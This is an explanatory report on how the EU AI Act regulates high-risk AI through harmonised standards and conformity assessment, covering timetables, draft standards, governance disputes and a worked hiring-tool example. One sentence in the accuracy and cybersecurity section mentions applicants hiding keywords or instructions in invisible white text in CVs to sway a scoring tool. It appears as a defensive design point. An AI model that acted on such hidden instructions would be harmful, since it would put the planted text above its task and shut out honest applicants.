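# How standards and conformity assessments reduce risks from high-risk AI systems

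## High-risk AI and the case for checking it before sale

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose to people. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are the next level down, and a provider may sell them only after showing that they meet a set of safety requirements. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited or no risk, and these face light duties or none. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work.

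This arrangement assumes that fewer people will come to harm if technical standards spell out what a safe system requires and someone checks each system against them before sale. Nobody has yet measured whether this is true of high-risk AI in Europe, because the duties on high-risk systems do not begin to apply until December 2027.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. However, the Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what the system is part of or what it is for, so a provider does not calculate a probability to find out whether its system is high-risk.

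The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act already regulate, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the AI system must be a safety component of such a product or the product itself, and the product must be one that an outside body has to assess before sale.

The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of an AI system that controls the closing of lift doors. Even if the provider designed it only to move passengers efficiently, it is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. Lift law also requires an outside assessment, so the system is high-risk. A music recommender in a connected toy is not high-risk, because its failure would not endanger anyone.

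Legislators narrowed this route slightly in July 2026, when they amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces the official text in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also removed machinery from the part of Annex I to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

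The use route covers systems that are high-risk because of the decisions they feed. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

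The European Commission's *Employment* page classes a hiring tool that compares CVs with a job description and ranks the candidates, for example in a "top 5", as high-risk. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but it is a primary input to their decision, and it could place women or men, or people with disabilities, lower on the list. A tool that only schedules interviews is not classed as high-risk, because it does not influence who gets the job.

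The scheduler falls under an exception in Article 6. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so the Commission classifies a tool for background checks on applicants as high-risk.

The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning, give it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. A provider that judges its product too leniently therefore avoids the requirements, at least until an authority checks. To limit such errors, Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19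 May.

The two routes lead to different kinds of harm, and the same requirements have to deal with both. A faulty lift door causes an injury that a doctor can record, while a biased ranking can make an applicant lose an opportunity without ever learning about it.

### The working parts

A small vocabulary recurs throughout the subject. Most of the terms have a legal definition in Article 3.

| Term | Meaning |
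|---|---|
| Essential requirements | The broad legal demands on a high-risk system in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act |
| Harmonised standard | A European technical standard that standards bodies write at the Commission's request; it has legal effect once its reference is in the EU's Official Journal |
| Presumption of conformity | The legal assumption that a system meeting such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless an authority shows otherwise |
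| Conformity assessment | The procedure for showing, before sale or use, that a system meets the requirements |
| Notified body | An outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments |
| CE marking | The mark by which a provider declares that a product meets the EU law that applies to it |
| Market surveillance authority | The public body that checks products already on the market and can order a fix, withdrawal or recall |

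Suppose a firm wants to sell a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the essential requirements, the firm must control the tool's risks, and a harmonised standard describes how its engineers can do that in practice. Before the tool goes on sale, either the firm or a notified body carries out a conformity assessment, depending on the type of system. If the tool passes, the firm signs a declaration, affixes the CE marking and starts selling. The market surveillance authority can intervene if it later emerges that the tool does not meet the requirements. An employer who buys the tool sees the marking and the instructions for use, and relies on others to have examined the evidence.

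The essential requirements concern risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, turns them into questions for the provider, such as whether humans oversee the system and whether it is accurate and robust. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, legislators named the hazards: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and a lack of transparency. Ordinary product law does little about most of these. For example, the lift directive contains no method for testing a machine-learning model that decides when the doors close.

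### Where the model comes from

The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. Before then, European legislators tried to write technical detail into the law, down to the dimensions of components. Member states had to agree unanimously, negotiations over a single product could last for years, and technology often changed before the text was ready. In May 1985 the member states' ministers adopted a resolution on a "New Approach". Legislators would set only the aims a product must meet, which became known as essential requirements. European standards bodies, in which industry experts do most of the drafting, would supply the technical detail.

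Standards stayed voluntary under this scheme, but a manufacturer that departed from them had to show by other means that its product met the legal aims. A manufacturer that followed them received the presumption of conformity, and national authorities had to admit its product to their markets. The EU later applied the scheme to pressure vessels, toys, machinery, medical devices and many other products. The AI Act applies it to software that learns from data, and extends it beyond physical safety to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

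The practice of sorting AI by level of risk has a separate origin. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces it to the 1990s, when British policymakers worried that heavy regulation was holding industry back. Regulators seldom have the time or money to supervise everyone equally, so they rank firms or activities by risk and concentrate on the riskiest. Drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry explains that someone has to decide who is at risk, how much risk is tolerable, how to assess and categorise it, and what resources each category should get. In the AI Act, legislators made many of those choices in advance when they drew up the two annexes.

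Other jurisdictions have adopted the EU's high-risk category more readily than its system of conformity assessment and marking. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and hiring to manage risks, keep documentation and provide human oversight. The law also provides for certification, but operators need only make an effort to obtain it. Colorado's act of 2024, as first passed, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, and required deployers to carry out impact assessments. It gave a legal defence to firms that found and cured a violation themselves while following a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This gave standards some legal weight, much as the EU's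 presumption of conformity does. But the act did not require assessment by an outside body before sale, and in 2025 legislators postponed its start date.

### The claim in five links

The Commission's main argument for checking high-risk AI systems before sale, instead of relying on courts and regulators to punish harm afterwards, is that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether an applicant for a job or a public benefit suffered an unfair disadvantage, and people cannot complain about harm they have not detected. A single defect can also affect many people, because one provider may sell the same ranking tool to hundreds of employers. An assessor with access to the system and its test data can look for patterns that no single applicant could see.

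For a check before sale to reduce harm, five things have to be true:

1. The standard names the hazards that matter. A standard for hiring tools that dealt only with average accuracy would overlook a tool that is accurate on average and wrong about disabled applicants.
2. The provider changes the system because of the standard. If the firm merely improves its paperwork, applicants are no better off.
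3. The assessment finds shortfalls. The assessor needs suitable tests, enough access to the system, and the willingness to report a bad result.
4. Shortfalls lead to correction or refusal. An assessor's finding protects nobody if the product goes on sale unchanged.
5. Protection lasts while the system is in use. The provider may update the tool, and employers may use it on applicants quite unlike those in the test data.

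A chain of this kind can be weak even when each link looks fairly strong. If each link holds in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five hold in about 59 cases out of 100 (0.9⁵). At eight out of ten, the figure drops to about 33. These illustrative numbers are somewhat pessimistic, because a conscientious provider that removes a hazard at the second link leaves nothing for the assessor to find. The prospect of an assessment may also be the reason the provider is conscientious. The third and fourth links matter most for firms that would otherwise cut corners.

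Fry's main objection to risk-based regulation concerns the first link. Again following Black, Fry argues that some AI technologies involve deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. Calling this "risk" suggests a precision that does not exist. Fry adds that deciding what counts as a risk is a value judgement that tends to favour dominant groups and leave out marginalised ones.

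The objection is stronger for some hazards than others. An assessor can compare a hiring tool's error rates for men and women without knowing how likely discrimination is across the labour market, and a standard can require that comparison. But standards writers cannot specify a test in advance for hazards that nobody has thought of yet, or for harms that arise only from the way a particular deployer uses a system. Fry's point about value judgements applies even to the hiring tool comparison, since someone has to choose which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept.

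Later sections test the links against evidence. Some of it concerns AI, but much of it comes from medical devices and other products that have been certified for decades.

### The timetable and the reasons for the delay

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the duties for high-risk AI. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

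The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, which the European Union's legal database labels the date of signature. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, instead gives 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and Council adopted it.

Legislators explained the delay in the preamble. Standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt where standards are lacking) and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Legislators wrote that keeping the old date would have jeopardised the effective application of the duties and risked a significant increase in costs. They also stated that the compliance burden had proved heavier than expected. They did not cite any finding that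 high-risk systems are safer than they had supposed.

The preamble also presents the amendments as leaving the level of protection unchanged. That may be true once the duties apply, but the postponement leaves people with less protection until then. Someone whom a ranking tool screens out in early 2027 can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but not on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the duty of certain deployers of Annex III systems to assess effects on fundamental rights before use also begins only on 2 December 2027.

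Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. If a provider lawfully places even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it may go on selling units of the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change makes the system subject to the full requirements, including the conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers and banks have no such deadline. A provider with a finished product therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and then leave its design alone, even where a redesign would make it safer.

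Whether the new dates hold depends largely on the standards. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had come out, covering quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development.

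## How legal requirements are turned into technical standards

The AI Act's essential requirements are short and general. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Engineers need more specific criteria to test whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate", and legislators left the detail to harmonised standards.

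### From request to legal effect

The EU recognises three private standards organisations: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation; CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering; and ETSI, which works mainly on telecommunications. The European Commission begins by sending one or more of them a request for standards. For AI, it sent the first request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, about a year before legislators finished the AI Act. In 2025 it replaced that request with a second, M/613, which follows the Act's final text. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how they have helped small firms and civil society groups take part.

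CEN and CENELEC had already set up a committee for AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. These bodies appoint experts, who write the drafts in working groups and try to reach consensus. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the Act to the experts and warn of problems early, but do not draft or vote.

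A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national bodies publish the text and collect comments. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country may respond, even if they don't belong to the national body. JTC 21 then revises the text, and under the ordinary rules the national bodies hold a formal vote on it.

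The European Commission then reviews the standard. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said it would do this with its own staff and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the firm that makes it.

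In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried out the checklist on all the drafts for the AI Act. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. The Commission considered whether an existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, could be used for the Act's quality management rules. It concluded that the standard had a different concept of risk and a different overall objective, so JTC 21 had to write a new one.

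If the review is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity then applies. Following a standard is voluntary, but European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho observed in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that it can in practice be the only way for a firm to demonstrate compliance. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

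### A shortcut past the final vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the late AI standards, which they wanted ready by the last quarter of 2026. The two organizations announced that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts in the announcement.

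The boards also agreed to drop the formal vote on any draft that passed its enquiry. In that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start immediately after publication.

The shortcut saves time, but it makes commenting much less useful. For example, a disability organisation might notice during an enquiry that a draft would let providers test a hiring tool without any disabled applicants. Under the ordinary procedure, JTC 21 can correct the draft before the standard has any legal effect. Under the shortcut, if the national bodies approve the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC publish it uncorrected. Once the Commission has cited the standard, providers can rely on it until a new version replaces it. The national bodies can prevent this by rejecting the draft at the enquiry, and the Commission can prevent it by refusing to cite the standard,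 but either decision would cause further delay.

CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and justified it by the urgent demand for standards. That demand has since become less urgent because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties. The measure also did not deliver every standard on time. DIN, the German standards body, lists the draft on risk management in *AI Risk Management* (2026) with a public enquiry that ran until 11 November 2026, so the standard could hardly have been finished before the end of the year.

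EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard JTC 21 has completed for the Act, and it seems to have followed the ordinary procedure. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in an online standards catalogue, records that a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026.

### One cited standard and many drafts

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, published in the Official Journal on 14 October.

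CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* explains that the standard mainly supports Article 17 of the Act. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, meaning documented rules for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products. This duty is separate from the essential requirements, so a provider has a recognised standard for organising its work but none yet for its system's accuracy, data quality or human oversight.

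In July 2026, Luxembourg's standards authority counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026). Many have little to do with the essential requirements. One published standard, for instance, sets out the skills of professional AI ethicists.

JTC 21 was still reorganizing the draft standards for the Act in 2026. It had planned a two-part "trustworthiness framework", with logging, transparency and human oversight in the first part and accuracy and robustness in the second. It has since given logging, transparency and human oversight a part each. Accuracy is now part 4, and robustness does not appear in any of the new titles. The German entry for part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary is about transparency. Another DIN entry, also titled *AI trustworthiness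 framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the part 4 project.

iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for risk management, *AI Risk Management*, and for logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, show that both drafts went to enquiry about 15 months after their deadline of 12 February 2025. The prefix "prEN" in the table marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage | Recorded by |
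|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026; German enquiry closed on 11 November | iTeh Standards, DIN |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development; German draft expected in January 2027 | DIN |
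| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

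The catalogue lists publication dates of 30 March 2027 for the risk management standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard, which would be eight and six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If it takes as long for these two standards, providers will have five months to work with the cited version of the risk management standard and three months for logging. They will probably have less time for the accuracy standard, because work on it started later.

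### One requirement from law to draft

Risk management is the clearest example of how a legal requirement is turned into a standard. Under Article 9, the provider must take measures such that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after those measures, "is judged to be acceptable". Legislators did not specify who makes this judgement or how much risk is acceptable.

The draft standard, prEN 18228, turns this sentence into a procedure of 71 pages. As the table of contents in iTeh Standards' sample shows, the provider has to work through roughly these steps:

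1. Adopt a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable, and set criteria both for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.
2. Describe the system's intended purpose and the misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee.
3. Identify hazards and the situations in which they could harm someone, and estimate the risks.
4. Compare the risks with the criteria.
5. Test the system according to a written plan, which may include tests in real-world conditions.
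6. Introduce measures to control the risks, following an order of preference, and verify that they work.
7. Compare the remaining risks with the criteria again, first individually and then as a whole.
8. Collect information once the system is in use, and act on it.

The draft defines key terms as well as setting the order of work. JTC 21 took its definition of harm from an international guide on product safety and added interference with fundamental rights. According to the notes on the definition, such interference counts whether or not the person is aware of it. An applicant whom a biased ranking tool screens out has suffered harm under this definition, even if she never finds out why she did not get an interview. A provider that looked only for physical injury would not be following the standard. On this point the draft supports the case for standards, because it directs engineers to a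 hazard that ordinary product standards leave out.

The draft is much less definite about how much harm is acceptable. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two firms sell ranking tools. One allows the share of women its tool shortlists to be at most two percentage points below the share of men, and the other allows a gap of ten points. If each firm can support its choice with evidence and applies it consistently, both could in principle follow the same standard, although women would fare quite differently under the two tools.

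The general requirements for criteria in the main text may narrow such differences, as may an annex on objective evidence for the criteria. But the annex is "informative", which in a standard means that it offers guidance and is not binding. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) described the draft as setting out methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. That is compatible with the scope clause, because the draft contains a method for reaching the level and leaves the choice of level to the provider.

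### Process and threshold

Engineers distinguish two kinds of standard. A threshold standard sets a value that the product must meet. For example, a standard for lifts can limit how forcefully the doors close, and an inspector can check this with a gauge in minutes. A process standard sets out what the manufacturer must do, such as identify hazards or keep records, and an inspector checks whether the manufacturer did it. prEN 18228 and EN 18286 are both process standards.

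The draft on logging lies somewhere in between. It requires the system to be able to record events automatically, which an assessor can check on the system itself. The provider decides how much detail suits the system's purpose, but a rule in iTeh Standards' sample limits this freedom. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough to identify the harm and trace its cause, though the rule doesn't set a number of days. The draft also has separate clauses for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. These cover matters such as the input data and the people who review the results.

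There are good reasons for the risk management standard to specify a process rather than thresholds. JTC 21 is writing standards for every sector at once, and no single error rate could suit both a lift door and a tool that ranks CVs. A threshold would also soon be out of date, because the state of the art in AI changes within months, while the risk management draft alone will have taken years. A threshold can also become a target, so that a firm able to reduce errors further has no reason to do so once it has passed.

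When a standard lets providers set their own criteria, the assessment becomes less informative. An assessor can establish that a provider set criteria, tested against them and kept its documentation in order, but may have no clause to cite if the criteria were lenient. Buyers also learn less from the marking, because two products that carry it may have met very different criteria.

Process standards also fit poorly with the Commission's own checklist. A draft that lets each provider choose its acceptable level of risk leaves providers considerable discretion, even if their choices need not be arbitrary. The draft also contains clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence, although the checklist favours requirements on the product. This is partly because Articles 9 and 17 of the Act require management systems, and a standard for them has to describe an organisation. The difficulty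 will be greater with accuracy, which is a property of the product. The summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes planned "requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems" across all sectors, and that breadth makes common minimum values unlikely.

### Who decides what risk to rights is acceptable

Technical committees have long decided how much physical danger is acceptable. They have injury statistics to work from, and most people agree that physical injury is bad. Deciding what risks to fundamental rights are acceptable is harder. In her letter opening the inquiry, Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones about how to design and use high-risk systems so that they protect rights adequately.

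JTC 21 has left the largest of these choices, how much risk is acceptable, to the provider. prEN 18228 defines an acceptable risk as one that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and the provider has to work out what those values are. This may be better than a single figure set by a committee of engineers, since the provider at least knows the system and its setting. But the provider, unlike the committee as a whole, also makes money from finding the risk acceptable.

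Consultation is supposed to compensate for this. The draft describes it as useful for taking different views into account when a provider defines its criteria, and allows charities, lawyers or other representatives to speak for those affected. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the version of the quality management standard that went to public enquiry, included an annex on consulting people about fundamental rights, which was also informative (non-binding). A provider that consults widely and then disregards what it hears would be hard to fault under guidance of this kind.

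The draft's approach to risk also differs from the way courts assess interference with rights. The draft follows product safety practice and, like the Act, defines risk by probability and severity. A court usually asks whether an interference had a legal basis, served a legitimate aim and was proportionate, and a low probability does not answer those questions. The draft partly addresses this problem by distinguishing absolute rights, which may never be limited, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be restricted under certain conditions. No level of interference with an absolute right can be acceptable, while an informative annex discusses how to set criteria for qualified rights.

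A technical committee can therefore usefully require providers to look for discrimination, record how much difference between groups they tolerate, and show their evidence. This lets an assessor or a market surveillance authority see the value judgement, but the committee cannot make that judgement legitimate. If the EU wanted a common limit, legislators could write one into the Act, or the Commission could set one through common specifications, for which it would be politically answerable. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications, though it said it would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate.

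### The dispute over who writes the standards

If standards involve political choices, it matters who drafts them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not see who was taking part. The group wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would require publishing experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and making consultants disclose their clients.

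Corporate Europe Observatory based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting should be open as well.

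The European Commission rejected that conclusion. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the judgments do not extend to drafts and minutes. It added that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also defended industry's role, saying that firms have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. Conflict-of-interest rules like those for expert groups, it said, would exclude every expert who works for a provider of AI systems.

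In response to the charge of dominance, the Commission cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's group on inclusiveness. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, whose interests the complainant wanted disclosed. Only authorised users can see the results, and the Commission said it held no official statistics. The platform that holds the results shows only which national body appointed each expert. These gaps also make it hard for Corporate Europe Observatory to prove its claim.

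Head counts don't show how much influence each group has, because influence depends on time and votes. Four organisations receive EU money to represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standardisation generally. The Commission put the average annual grants at €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, which represents workers. In JTC 21, Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness group. ECOS seems only to monitor the work.

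At a CEN and CENELEC (2026) seminar for committee officers in January, ETUC said that only professional standardisers could afford to take part in standard-setting. The national bodies hold the votes, and ETUC said it does not have 34 experts to send to all of them. It can submit a formal opinion on a standard, but it called this right "nice to have" with "limited teeth". Such an organisation depends heavily on its comments during the enquiry, the stage that the October 2025 shortcut weakened.

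After reading the Commission's reply, Anjinho considered the question of openness unresolved. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to establish what legal means the Commission had for demanding more openness from the standards organisations.

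She issued her decision on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to increase civil society participation. She still encouraged it to press for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions.

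The decision covers only the Commission's conduct, which is all the Ombudsman can investigate, and does not establish whether large companies dominate JTC 21. It came two weeks after the German enquiry on the draft risk management standard had closed. Any new openness will therefore benefit less advanced drafts, such as the one on accuracy, more than the risk management standard, which providers will use to decide how much risk to accept.

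## What following a standard changes in the system and the firm

A standard can lower risk before any assessor sees the product. Engineers who follow it may look for a fault they would otherwise have missed, and find it while the design is still easy to change. The tool that ranks job applicants is an example, but its details here are invented because no provider has yet had to build one under the Act's requirements. Suppose a firm trains the tool on CVs and past hiring decisions from several employers. The tool gives each applicant a score out of 100 and shows recruiters the top five.

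### The ranking tool under each requirement

The firm starts with risk management. The draft standard on this, which iTeh Standards publishes in part, distinguishes between a hazard, the hazardous situation in which someone encounters it, and the harm that may follow. The hazard might be that the model has learned to mark down CVs with gaps in employment. The hazardous situation arises when a mother returning to work applies and the recruiter reads only the five highest-ranked CVs. The harm is that she loses an interview for a reason unrelated to her ability.

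To estimate the risk, engineers can test the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in the career gap. If the gap lowers an applicant's score by 12 points on average, many such applicants will drop out of the top five. Under Article 9, the provider should first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add protective measures, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The design change here would be to withhold employment dates from the model and retrain it. Telling recruiters in the manual to watch out for career gaps would be cheaper, but it cannot replace a feasible redesign.

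The engineers then run the paired CVs again, because the model may still infer a career gap from other details, such as a short list of jobs for someone who graduated 20 years ago. If the remaining difference is above the limit that the firm set in advance, they have to change the tool further or keep it off the market.

Article 10 requires data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The firm might find that people with foreign qualifications make up 2% of its training CVs but 15% of the applicants its customers expect. It would then collect more of these CVs before training, so that the tool does not rank good candidates low merely because the training data included few degrees like theirs.

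Biased labels are harder to repair. If the data labels applicants as "good candidates" because recruiters hired them, and the recruiters preferred men, more of the same data will only strengthen that preference in the model. The firm needs a different label, such as trained reviewers' ratings of applicants against the job description. To find the bias, it may also need data on applicants' ethnicity or disability, which creates a new danger. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) lists the leakage and misuse of sensitive information among the 40 AI-specific sources of risk it derives from the Act's requirements.

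For record-keeping, engineers could make the tool store the model version, the scores and the recruiter's selection for every vacancy. The firm can then trace a complaint to its cause and find other applicants whom the same fault affected. Logs do not prevent the first unfair ranking, but they can help the firm keep the fault from continuing for years.

The firm has to state the tool's limits in the instructions for use that it gives deployers. Suppose it tested the tool only on office jobs. An employer might still use it to select apprentices, whose CVs contain almost no work history, and turn away good school-leavers. The firm would state this limit in the instructions, and could also make the tool display a warning whenever a recruiter enters a different kind of vacancy. The draft risk management standard covers such use under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can be unintentional.

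Human oversight is partly a defence against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruiter with 300 applications has good reason to accept the tool's top five without reading the rest. The designers could hide the scores until the recruiter has opened a mixed sample of CVs, including some the tool ranked low. This should save some strong candidates whom the tool misjudged. It may also let the recruiter's own prejudices influence the choice again, so the firm would have to test whether the shortlists improve.

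Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For accuracy, the firm might require the tool to miss no more than one in twenty of the applicants whom expert reviewers consider suitable, and hold back any version that does worse. This protects suitable applicants from a careless update, although showing reliably that a version meets the limit takes careful statistics. For security, engineers could strip invisible text from CVs before scoring, because some applicants hide keywords or instructions in white type on a white page and would otherwise take places from honest applicants.

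### How much of the Act concerns the system itself

Each of these changes alters the tool, but many of the Act's requirements affect it only indirectly. Schnitzer and colleagues split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four raters then sorted these into those that directly address an AI-specific source of risk, those that prescribe a process, and those that prescribe a document.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
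|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Only 31% of the requirements fall in the first group, but a single requirement for representative data may protect more people than several about the contents of a manual. The process requirements can also lead to design changes, as the example of career gaps shows. The classification is somewhat uncertain because all four raters were AI engineers or researchers at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements address AI-specific risks.

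Still, the Act relies heavily on providers to find risks themselves. Schnitzer and colleagues note that none of the 27 requirements explicitly addresses distribution shift, which occurs when the data a system processes in use differ from its training data. This could affect a ranking tool after a recession, when many capable people have recent gaps in their CVs. Article 9 obliges providers to deal with foreseeable risks of this kind, which they must first identify themselves.

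### What a quality management system adds

Improvements to the tool will not last if they depend on one careful engineer, so Article 17 requires a quality management system. EN 18286 is the cited standard for this. iTeh Standards publishes part of the October 2025 draft, which shows what such a system involves, although the final wording may differ.

The draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, while ISO 9001, the general quality standard, also includes meeting customers' expectations. The difference matters for a hiring tool because applicants need protection but the employer is the customer. An employer may be very happy with a fast tool that treats some applicants unfairly.

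Article 17 requires the firm to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, and the draft has a clause on roles and authorities. At the firm that makes the ranking tool, one named manager could have the power to stop a release when the difference between men and women exceeds the limit, even if the sales team has promised the new version to a customer.

The firm also needs procedures for managing changes. Suppose an engineer replaces the model that reads the CVs with a cheaper one and unknowingly brings back the penalty for career gaps. The procedures require her to record the change, repeat the relevant tests, and check whether the change is a substantial modification, meaning one that was not planned in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. If it is, the system needs a new assessment. The draft has a separate clause on the supply chain,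 which matters if the firm buys its model from another company that updates it.

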